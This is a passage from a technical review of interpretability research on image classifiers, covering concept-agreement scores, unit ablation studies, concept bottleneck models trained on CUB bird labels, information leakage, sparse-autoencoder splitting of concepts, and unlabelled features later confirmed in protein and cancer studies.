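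They tested this method by adding patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing the activation back restored the activation faster than patches chosen by where the feature was most active. They also inspected 100 features in each layer and found that some were most active away from the part of the image that activated them. These displaced features were scarce in early layers but made up about 14% of those inspected in one late layer. An overlap score for these features would measure the wrong part of the image.

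Two features can also be active in the same place but represent different properties. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, give an example in which one feature represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Both would overlap the same outline equally well. To tell such features apart, the researchers change one feature's activation and use a separate decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture:

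h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Here h is the original list of activations at one patch, z is how active the feature is there, w is the feature's direction, and γ sets the strength of the change. If γ is 0, the feature disappears, and if γ is 2, its activation doubles. If raising γ makes a bird's spots denser, the feature is probably related to density.

To test whether these reconstructions help explain features, they had a language model predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for CUB photographs with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

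| Evidence about the feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% |
| Strongest examples | 64.3% |
| Strongest examples and reconstructions | 65.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 70.3% |
| All examples and reconstructions | 71.4% |

The reconstructions helped only a little, while pictures that did not activate the feature helped much more. This fits the result of the extra-labels test, since we can't tell how broad a feature is from its strongest examples alone. Even with all the evidence, the language model was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a short name such as "striped breast" probably leaves out a lot.

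These experiments can show what a feature responds to, but not whether a classifier uses it to name a species. Klotz and colleagues' main experiments didn't include a species classifier.

### Features that a network has but doesn't use

A feature may respond to exactly the right concept and still have no influence on the network's answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises this concern about features with visually coherent examples. Researchers have been testing the influence of single neurons for years by removing them, and the early results seemed to contradict each other.

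Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_other is its average for all the rest. A unit that averaged 0.9 for Cedar Waxwings and 0.1 for other birds would have a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

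Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428. This is weaker evidence against explanations based on recognisable units than it seems, because selectivity for a class isn't the same as agreement with a concept. A unit that detects yellow bellies would respond to many species, so its class selectivity might be low. Morcos and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to other features, but they didn't test this.

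Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but looked at each class separately. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by only 0.14 points, so it is easy to miss in an average.

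The largest drop is picked from 365, and removing even an irrelevant unit would probably produce a drop somewhere. But chance doesn't easily explain a drop of 50 points, or why removing the waterfall unit also caused drops for fountains and hot springs. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a drop of over ten points on at least one class when removed.

Zhou and colleagues also compared these drops with the units' Network Dissection scores. Removing a unit with a higher concept IoU tended to cause a larger drop in its most affected class. This is direct evidence that agreement is related to use, although class selectivity was more strongly related to the drops. They suggest that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes, as we would expect of a unit that detects beds, since beds appear in several kinds of room.

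Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He notes that removing a unit lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, and infers that even removing all 37 units that matched "airplane" in one network would probably have little effect on its recognition of airplanes. The average is a fair reason not to assume that a matched unit is important. But the inference about the 37 units is doubtful, because when only one unit is missing, others that do the same job can compensate for it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

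*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises the same concern about redundancy, and also points out that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. Their later paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), concludes from the results that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that it can make them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first stages of learning.

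These results make it risky to assume that an accurate bird network must contain a unit for Cedar Waxwings. They don't show whether a particular network with such a unit relies on it. A network that could have learned the species without a yellow-belly feature might still depend on the one it has.

### When agreement is informative

Defenders of agreement scores can accept most of these criticisms. They need a high score only to make it more likely, not certain, that a network uses a concept, and baselines and interventions can show how much more likely. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats an autoencoder's features as hypotheses to test. On this view, agreement is a good way to decide which of 24,576 dictionary entries to test first. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not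 of the autoencoders themselves.

The evidence partly supports this defence. In the bird experiments, Klotz and colleagues found that autoencoders with higher agreement generally had higher response scores. In the experiments on everyday scenes, where they removed whole objects from photographs, the relationship was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Each data point in these comparisons was a whole autoencoder, so even the bird result doesn't show that the best-matching features within one autoencoder respond best. The comparison of individual units by Zhou and colleagues is more relevant to the defence, but it comes from a much older network that classified scenes.

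Interventions need baselines too. In another test, Korznikov and colleagues tried to change one fact in a language model without changing others, for example by making it place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.73, but those with completely random directions scored around 0.6. A training procedure chose which features to change for each edit, so it could search a huge dictionary for a combination that worked. A successful edit is therefore much better evidence when the same procedure fails with random features, or when the researcher chose the feature before seeing the effect.

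None of these studies followed a feature all the way from a CUB label to a network's choice of species. A researcher could do this for the waxwings by using one set of photographs to choose the yellow-belly feature, then editing the bellies in another set. If greying the bellies lowers both the feature's activation and the score for Cedar Waxwing, she could run the edited photographs again while holding the feature at its original value. If the score recovers, and doing the same with random features doesn't have that effect, she has good evidence that the network uses belly colour through that feature.

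## What happens when networks are trained to predict bird concepts

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their features without concept labels. A concept bottleneck model is trained to match human concept labels, using a loss that penalises every disagreement between its concept scores and the labels. On CUB, the usual test for these models, they often match about 95% of the labels. But a model's score for "yellow belly" may depend mostly on the bird's head and hardly change when the belly is hidden.

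### Concepts first, then the species

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compute an answer ŷ from a photograph x in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

The first part, g, gives one score for each concept, and the second part, f, turns those scores into a species. To build g, the researchers resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept. For birds, f is a single layer that adds up the concept scores with different weights for each species. The photograph can affect the answer only through the concept scores, which is why they call that layer a bottleneck.

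They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** train g on the concept labels, and train f separately on the true labels.
- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
- **Joint:** train both together, minimising the species loss plus λ times the concept loss.

Only joint training lets errors about the species change how the model computes its concept scores. It was also the most accurate of the three at identifying species on CUB, at 80.1%, compared with about 76% for the other two. An ordinary network reached 82.5%. All three methods matched about 97% of the concept labels.

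The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the joint model reached 51.8%. They suggest that the concepts helped because several species share each one, so each concept appeared on several backgrounds in training.

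The main attraction of these models is that users can correct a concept by hand, and f then recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the labels for one group of related traits at a time, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Corrections helped the independent model more than the joint one.

### One list of traits for each species

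The labels in these experiments describe species rather than individual photographs. CUB's workers often disagreed about similar traits, such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow received the label "black wings". The researchers then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

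They acknowledge that the vote doesn't account for hidden body parts or for differences between males and females or between young and adult birds. The vote also allows a model to get every concept right without using any of the traits. For example, a model that recognises a Cedar Waxwing by its head only has to reproduce the Cedar Waxwing's list of traits.

Suppose a program identifies the species correctly in a proportion a of photographs and always copies out the list for the species it has chosen. When it chooses wrongly, the two species' lists agree on a proportion s of the labels. Its concept accuracy is then

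a + (1 − a)s.

With the joint model's species accuracy of 80.1%, this program would match the joint model's concept accuracy of 96.9% if s were about 0.84. That value seems plausible, since classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike. The joint model's concept accuracy is therefore consistent with the model working this way, though the calculation doesn't show that it does.

Training favours this shortcut. If a Cedar Waxwing's belly is hidden behind a branch, the species-level label may still be "yellow belly", so the loss penalises a model that gives the trait a low score. The labels also make the simulated corrections look better than real ones would, because each correction came from the species' list and so gave the model information about the species as well as the photograph. Koh and colleagues left out traits that weren't visible, but they call the results optimistic.

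Saralajew and colleagues measured how well the species-level labels describe individual photographs by comparing them with workers' labels for each photograph. The two labels agreed for about 82% of all photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when they kept just the labels that workers were most certain of. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker had marked a trait that the species' list left out.

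They conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting traits from the species. That is a little too strict, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes, and a model that detected traits perfectly would not repeat them, so it could score higher. Still, an accuracy of 95% on these labels is a reason to suspect that the model is predicting traits from the species rather than detecting them.

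Saralajew and colleagues also tested how much the traits reveal about the species by training three kinds of classifier to name it from the 112 per-image labels, without the picture. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5%. Concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a network can detect how yellow a belly is, while a label records only whether it is yellow. But the gap is large enough that it's worth asking where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

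### Information leakage

Some of it comes from information leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) describes this as a model exploiting unintended information encoded in its concepts, and measures separately how much the concepts leak about the answer and about each other. For example, a model might score "yellow belly" at 0.90 for every Cedar Waxwing and 0.95 for every goldfinch. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but f could use the difference to tell the species apart.

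Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage with knee x-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis. They trained models that each used only one concept. Models that predicted the grade from the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the x-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. An estimate of a concept can predict the grade better than the concept's true value only if the estimate also contains other information.

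Saralajew and colleagues used a linear probe to look for leakage in bird models. The probe is a simple classifier that they trained to name the species from a finished model's concept scores. If the probe does worse than the model, the model may be using information that its concept scores don't contain. They tested a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. The concept embedding model predicts the species from the lists, but a user normally inspects only the scores.

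| Model and training labels | Model's species accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The embedding model trained on per-image labels lost 15 percentage points when only its scores were available. A probe on its hidden lists recovered the full accuracy, so those lists contained the missing information. Rounding, which removes any information in the decimals, made a large difference to this model. It made almost no difference with species-level labels, because a list of yes-or-no answers can itself identify the species.

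To find out how so much information about the species gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the picture could affect each score. They trained networks on the species-level concept labels alone, then measured how well a probe could identify the species from the scores. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and in three of the networks each score came from the small square that matched best.

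| Area that can affect a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Limiting each score to 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, brought the probe close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. Most of the difference between 72% and 43% therefore seems to come from combining evidence across the picture. Some of it may arise because the researchers had to change the type of network, and because small squares can't contain a whole wing pattern or a bird's outline.

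Training the 33-pixel network on species as well as concepts made its scores more useful for naming species (the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%) but less accurate as descriptions of the bird (concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%).

Information about the species can also enter through the overall strength of a network's activations. A standard concept score is

s = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ,

where h is the list of activations, w is the concept's direction, and θ is the angle between them. The angle shows how well the activations match the concept, while ‖h‖ raises or lowers all the scores together. In one bottleneck model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both at 1 reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, though it hardly changed concept accuracy.

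### When the head stands in for the wing

A concept score can also be misleading because it depends on the wrong part of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues found attribution maps for "wing pattern" that covered the whole bird and maps for "leg colour" that missed the leg, though they warn that the maps may be unreliable. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye often contributed to the scores for many concepts.

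Each score from the network limited to 33-pixel squares comes from one known square, so no attribution map is needed. Saralajew and colleagues used this network to measure how often the square's centre fell within about 34 pixels of the labelled body part. They counted only cases in which the part was visible and the network had correctly predicted the trait.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
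|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the network mostly predicted wing, body and tail traits from the head. We would expect this if it had learned to recognise the species and reproduce that species' list of traits, since the head is especially useful for identifying CUB's species. Restricting each score to a small area therefore wasn't enough to make the score depend on the right area.

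Their last test works on any model. They blurred the part of the image that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by only 0.034 on average. Blurring a random area had half that effect, and blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect as blurring the right one. Yet blurring the right part changed the model's choice of species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost the same traits before and after the blurring, with no indication of why the answer had changed.

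Blurring is a weak test for colours because they survive it. But the same blurring of the relevant part lowered the 33-pixel network's scores by an average of 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it did remove evidence that a network could use. Most of this drop came from head traits, whose scores fell by 0.755, while scores for other traits fell by only 0.135.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided the problem with colours by covering parts in black. Covering the relevant part of a CUB bird changed a bottleneck model's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. For an embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, a model still predicted the tail's colour correctly with the tail covered. The method can detect a model that uses the right area. In artificial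 pictures, where the shape in one position revealed nothing about the shape in another, a bottleneck model's scores changed by 0.500 when the relevant area was covered and by 0.052 when an irrelevant one was.

The contrast between birds and artificial shapes suggests that correlated traits are a large part of the problem. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept is closely correlated with enough others, a model can predict it accurately from those others alone. Tail colour is easy to predict from the rest of a bird, so training on the labels does little to make the model use the tail.

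Post-hoc bottleneck models, which add concepts to a finished network, have similar problems. Researchers find a concept activation vector for each concept, then train a new layer to predict the species from how strongly each concept is present. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ranked the concepts by their contribution to each answer. The top-ranked concept was among the labels for CUB's test photographs only 49.3% of the time. For one photograph of an American Redstart, which has a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

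They also took the twelfth of each picture that was most active for the top-ranked concept and checked whether it contained the centre of the relevant body part. It did 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth. The most active half of the picture contained the centre 59% of the time.

### Birds with one unusual trait

If a model has learned to detect traits, it should recognise a familiar trait on a bird that doesn't normally have it. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38,400 computer-generated pictures, each showing one of 33 CUB species with one trait replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

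Image generators tend to ignore such requests and produce an ordinary Blue Jay. The researchers therefore generated each picture alongside a second one, of a bird with the desired trait, and kept the two similar during the early steps. They used another model to select the best tenth of the results. People who checked a sample judged 98.9% of the new labels correct.

The table shows how often each model reported the new trait, and how often it still reported the one that was no longer there.

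| Model and training labels | Reports the new trait | Still reports the old trait | Concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck, species-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck, species-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent bottleneck, per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint bottleneck, per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
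| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that no model detected the new trait more than 50% of the time, which they treat as chance. That comparison is less informative than one between the first two columns, because most traits are absent from most birds and a model may simply have learned to predict absence. The first two columns show that both bottleneck models with species-level labels predicted the old trait more often than the new one, even though only the new one was in the picture. For the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, one model predicted exactly the same traits as for an ordinary Blue Jay.

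The embedding model did better than its 45.7% suggests, because it reported the new trait over three times as often as the old one. This seems to conflict with the embedding model's poor response to blurring and masking, but this one was probably quite different from the one Saralajew and colleagues tested, which matched 94.9% of the species-level labels on ordinary photographs. A model that reproduces the species-level labels less closely can respond more to the picture.

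### When extra information is harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive. Most real lists of concepts are incomplete, and a model with an incomplete list may need extra information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. CUB's attributes, for example, don't reliably separate the Indigo Bunting from the Blue Grosbeak.

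This is a convincing argument against removing all extra information. Saralajew and colleagues agree with it, but they want to know where the information is before calling it harmless. If it is inside the score for "yellow belly", f learns to use that score as evidence about the whole bird. A user who examines the belly and corrects the score then changes the answer in ways she didn't intend. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, so we don't know how often this would mislead anyone.

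Developers could instead give the extra information a path from the photograph to the species prediction that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues discuss this option but point out that the separate path might also carry information about bellies. Correcting the belly score would then correct only part of the belly information the model used.

### Better labels and labelled parts

Training on per-image labels raised the share of correctly located body traits in the 33-pixel network from 18% to 46%, and of wing traits from 21% to 39%. The share for tail and leg traits remained below 10%. Per-image labels also lowered the joint bottleneck model's species accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. On the birds with one unusual trait, they made bottleneck models less likely to report the old trait, but also less likely to report the new one.

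Showing the model where the parts are works much better. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) built a model with a separate attention map for each of 12 body parts, so a wing concept can use only the information that the wing's map collects. During training, an extra loss term pulls each map towards the labelled position of its part. Ramachandram measures success by pointing accuracy, which is how often a map's peak falls within one patch of that position on a grid of 32 by 32 patches.

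Without any labelled positions, pointing accuracy was only 8.0%, although species accuracy was 86.4%. Labelling positions on about 27 photographs raised pointing accuracy to 52.8%, and labelling them on all 5,394 training photographs raised it to 70.4%. Species accuracy also rose slightly, to 88.9%. At least for photographs of a single bird, training the model to point accurately therefore took few extra labels and did not reduce species accuracy.

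However, an attention map in the right place doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from there. The model uses patch activations from DINOv3, which mix information between parts of the bird, so the patches highlighted for the wing may also contain information about the head.

Leakage also remained after the improvement in location. Joint training gave a species accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 77.1% when Ramachandram trained the species layer afterwards on fixed concept scores. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of the separately trained model but barely affected the jointly trained one, which could still use extra information in the exact sizes of its scores. Ramachandram recommends separate training when the concept scores have to mean what their names suggest, despite the lower accuracy.

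## What a low agreement score can mean

A low agreement score is as ambiguous as a high one. Suppose no feature found in a bird network closely matches the label "white wing bars". The network may not detect wing bars, or it may detect them but divide the bird up differently from the annotator. The explanation method may also have misrepresented the network, or the labels may be incomplete.

All four causes can produce the same score. For example, a bird might have two wing bars of 100 pixels each on a folded wing that covers 400 pixels in total.

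| Cause | What the map highlights | What the annotator outlined | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method blurs a feature that responds only to the bars | Both bars and 200 pixels around them | Both bars | 200/400 = 0.5 |
| The network has no feature for wing bars, only one for wings | The whole wing | Both bars | 200/400 = 0.5 |
| The network has a separate feature for each bar | One bar | Both bars | 100/200 = 0.5 |
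| The annotator missed a bar | Both bars | One bar | 100/200 = 0.5 |

A researcher who knows only that the score is 0.5 can't tell whether to replace the method, the labels or neither, and needs a separate test for each possible cause.

### Is the concept in the network at all?

To separate a failed method from a missing concept, researchers can look for the concept in the network's activations without using the explanation method. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, do this with a linear probe trained on the activations and the human labels. They then calculate

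normalised F1 = F1 of the best single feature / F1 of the probe.

If the probe reaches 0.8 and the best feature 0.4, the normalised score is 50%. The network contains the information, but no single feature captures it well. If the probe fails too, the concept is probably missing from that layer, or present only in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Mencattini and colleagues leave out any class on which the probe scores 0.6 or less, so a method doesn't score lower for failing to find a concept the network lacks.

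Kondapaneni and colleagues inferred that the network in *Less Is More* doesn't detect the Cedar Waxwing's white undertail, but their methods could all have missed it for the same reason. They could have used a probe to check. A probe that found the undertail would count against their inference, unless it was only recognising Cedar Waxwings. Testing the probe on photographs with only the undertail edited could rule that out. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the network uses the undertail.

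The method used to extract a network's features can greatly affect how many of them match human concepts. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared features of ESM-2, a network trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, with labels from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. At most 46 neurons in a layer clearly matched a label, and together they covered 15 concepts. When the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the same network, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched, covering up to 143 concepts. Someone who scored only the neurons might have concluded that the network represented few biological concepts.

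The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as there were neurons, so they had more chances of a match. But chance doesn't explain the difference, because when Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and trained new autoencoders on it, no features matched the biological concepts, although hundreds matched single types of amino acid.

### Splits and merges

When a network has a separate feature for each wing bar, each feature can map its bar perfectly and still get a low score. Each map covers 100 of the 200 labelled pixels, so its IoU is 0.5. Combined, the two maps cover exactly the 200 labelled pixels, so their IoU is 1. If a network divides a labelled region into k equal parts, a perfect map of one part scores 1/k.

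A feature can also cover several labels. Suppose a feature's map highlights a bird's beak (50 pixels) and its crown (150 pixels). Its IoU is 50/200 = 0.25 with the beak and 150/200 = 0.75 with the crown. Network Dissection would label this feature "crown", which leaves out the beak. If we combine the two labels, the IoU is 1.

We can therefore test for a split or a merge by combining maps or labels and scoring them again. Combining creates many more chances of a lucky match: 300 maps make 300 × 299/2 = 44,850 pairs. This makes held-out photographs and an untrained baseline even more important here than for single maps.

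Even a perfect combined score doesn't show whether the network treats the parts as one thing. The beak-and-crown feature could represent the front of the head, or it could respond separately to the two parts. To find out which, we could hide the crown and see whether the beak alone still activates the feature.

Another option is to change how the score counts partial matches. One of Simon and Zou's features responded to two amino acids in a type of protein region called a tyrosine recombinase domain. It never responded anywhere else in the test proteins, so its precision was perfect. But these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, and its recall, the share of labelled amino acids it found, was only 0.011. That gives an F1 of

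2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02.

The researchers counted recall by domain instead. Because the feature responded to two amino acids in every domain, its recall and F1 both rose to 1. This correction is sensible if the question is whether the feature detects the domain. But the new score can't distinguish a feature that covers a whole domain from one that picks out two positions in it, so a reader who sees only the label may think the feature responds to much more of the domain than it does.

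### Do sparse autoencoders break concepts apart?

Some splits may come from the explanation method rather than the network. Mencattini and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders tend to break up visual concepts because they treat each patch of a picture separately. Shuffling all the patches would not change the autoencoder's training loss. A ceiling or a lawn usually covers many neighbouring patches, but the loss doesn't favour one feature for the whole lawn over several features for scattered pieces of it.

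They designed an alternative, Spatial-SAE, which describes each patch i with two sets of features. The smooth set, sᵢ, is for content that the patch shares with its neighbours, and the local set is for whatever remains, such as edges and small objects. The training loss includes the penalty

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖², taken over pairs of nearby patches,

which grows when nearby patches have different smooth features. A second penalty discourages the local features from being the same across nearby patches.

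The researchers compared the two designs on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. Both autoencoders had 3,072 features, with 16 active in each patch.

| Measure | Standard autoencoder | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised F1 | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Variation in the activations reconstructed | 70.4% | 52.4% |

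Region coherence measures how much more alike the features of two patches are when both patches are in the same labelled region than when they are in different regions, for pairs of patches the same distance apart. Agreement also improved with three other types of autoencoder, and on a second collection of pictures without further tuning.

These results show that standard autoencoders have low agreement partly because of their design. It's less clear that Spatial-SAE describes the network better. It left 47.6% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 29.6% for the standard autoencoder. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because the loss is mostly in fine spatial detail, "where concepts do not live". But they use human outlines to locate the concepts. If DINOv2 represents the edge of a ceiling differently from the middle, two features describe the network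 more accurately than one, and a method that joins them overstates how closely the network matches human concepts.

Their experiments on artificial data partly answer this objection, because the researchers knew the true features. In all 300 comparisons using the type of autoencoder in the table, Spatial-SAE recovered those features better but reconstructed the activations worse. So better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate features. However, the researchers had built the artificial data from concepts that spread over neighbouring patches, as they believe real ones do. They showed that DINOv2's activations at neighbouring patches are related, but this doesn't show that its concepts have the shapes people draw.

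Intervening on a particular pair of features could help settle the matter. If a standard autoencoder has one feature for the edge of a ceiling and another for the middle, a researcher could turn each one down in the same patches and compare the effects on the network's answer. Similar effects would suggest that the autoencoder had split a single concept, while different effects would suggest that the network uses the distinction.

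### Concepts that nobody labelled

In other cases the feature is consistent and easy to recognise, but the labels don't include it. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, found many examples in a classifier they had designed to be easier to explain. They built a sparse autoencoder into the network, so that its answers depend only on the autoencoder's features. They also used a special type of layer that makes the contributions add up exactly:

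score for a class = sum of the features' contributions

activation of a feature = sum of the pixels' contributions

Because the maps come from the network's own computation, poor agreement is less likely to be caused by a blurred or misplaced map. This applies only to networks built this way, not to an ordinary classifier that someone wants to explain after training.

One feature responded to the masts of ships, which weren't among the labelled parts. Another responded to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than any of the labels covered. Others responded to grass, helmets and the windows of a minivan. Anyone can understand these concepts, but all of them would count as failures under a score based on the part labels.

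Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with another network. For each picture, they average DINOv2's activations over the pixels, giving more weight to those that contribute more to the feature. This produces one list of numbers, e(I), for each picture I. They then measure how similar these lists are across pictures:

consistency = Σ S(I) S(J) cos(e(I), e(J)), over all pairs of different pictures,

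where S(I) is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from picture I. If a feature always lands on helmets, DINOv2's activations there should be similar, and the score will be high.

The researchers subtract the consistency of random maps, which was almost zero across all of ImageNet but averaged 0.40 within a single class, because pictures of the same kind of thing resemble each other. Without this correction, a method that looked for features within one class at a time would have had a large advantage. After the correction, FaCT's features averaged 0.37 in one network, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a similar network without the autoencoder.

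They also tried the method on CUB. In the last block of the network, consistency rose from 0.32 to 0.58, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In an earlier block, they noticed many features for backgrounds, such as branches, water and land. These features would not count as matches to CUB's body-part labels, although they may be exactly what a user needs to know about.

This method removes one kind of human bias, because no annotator has to decide in advance which concepts exist. But it replaces the annotator's list with DINOv2's measure of similarity. If a classifier relied on a faint texture that DINOv2 doesn't capture, the feature could be perfectly consistent and still get a low score. Conversely, if DINOv2 mixes information between parts of a bird, as Aniraj and colleagues found in its successor, a feature that landed on the head in one photograph and the wing in another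 could look more consistent than it is.

The researchers also used human judgement to check the score. They asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the features were. All 38 gave rankings that correlated positively with the score, 33 of them above 0.4. This supports using the score to predict what people will find interpretable, but it can't show that the score is fair to features that people would find strange. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of using DINOv2 to evaluate features are an open question. Repeating the measurement with several differently trained networks would at least reveal which features' scores depend on the choice of network.

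### Unmatched features that proved to be real

The clearest evidence that labels can be wrong comes from proteins, where researchers can check another database for a missing label. One of Simon and Zou's features responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding label in Swiss-Prot. An agreement score would count the exception as the feature's error. But another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif in that protein, so the error was almost certainly in Swiss-Prot. A second feature revealed missing labels for a different type of domain in the same way. A third feature suggested where certain molecules bind, but Simon and Zou had no independent confirmation and said the suggestions needed further work.

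Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, later automated the search and found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a classification of protein structures. In all of these cases, the feature already matched a known concept and the list of proteins labeled with it was incomplete, so they are not evidence of concepts new to biology.

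Confirmation is harder and much rarer for a feature that matches no known concept. The best example comes from cancer research. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, researchers trained a system to predict patients' survival from images of tumour tissue, then sorted the image regions it had examined into groups that looked alike. The group with the highest predicted risk showed tumour cells together with fat, which the researchers called the "tumor adipose feature". *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that pathologists later learned to recognise and score this feature by eye.

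Another group, using a microscope and no network, had noticed that cancer cells in some tumours touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue between them. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes the two findings as "very similar but not identical" and dates both to the same year. A pooled analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, supports such contact as a sign of a poor outcome, though all the studies it included were retrospective.

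A network and a group of pathologists probably wouldn't independently arrive at nearly the same pattern if it were an accident of one set of images. It is still uncertain why the pattern predicts survival, and the original study couldn't rule out that differences in treatment played a part. Researchers picked this case because it looked promising, as they did with the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, so we can't infer from it how often an unmatched feature is worth learning.

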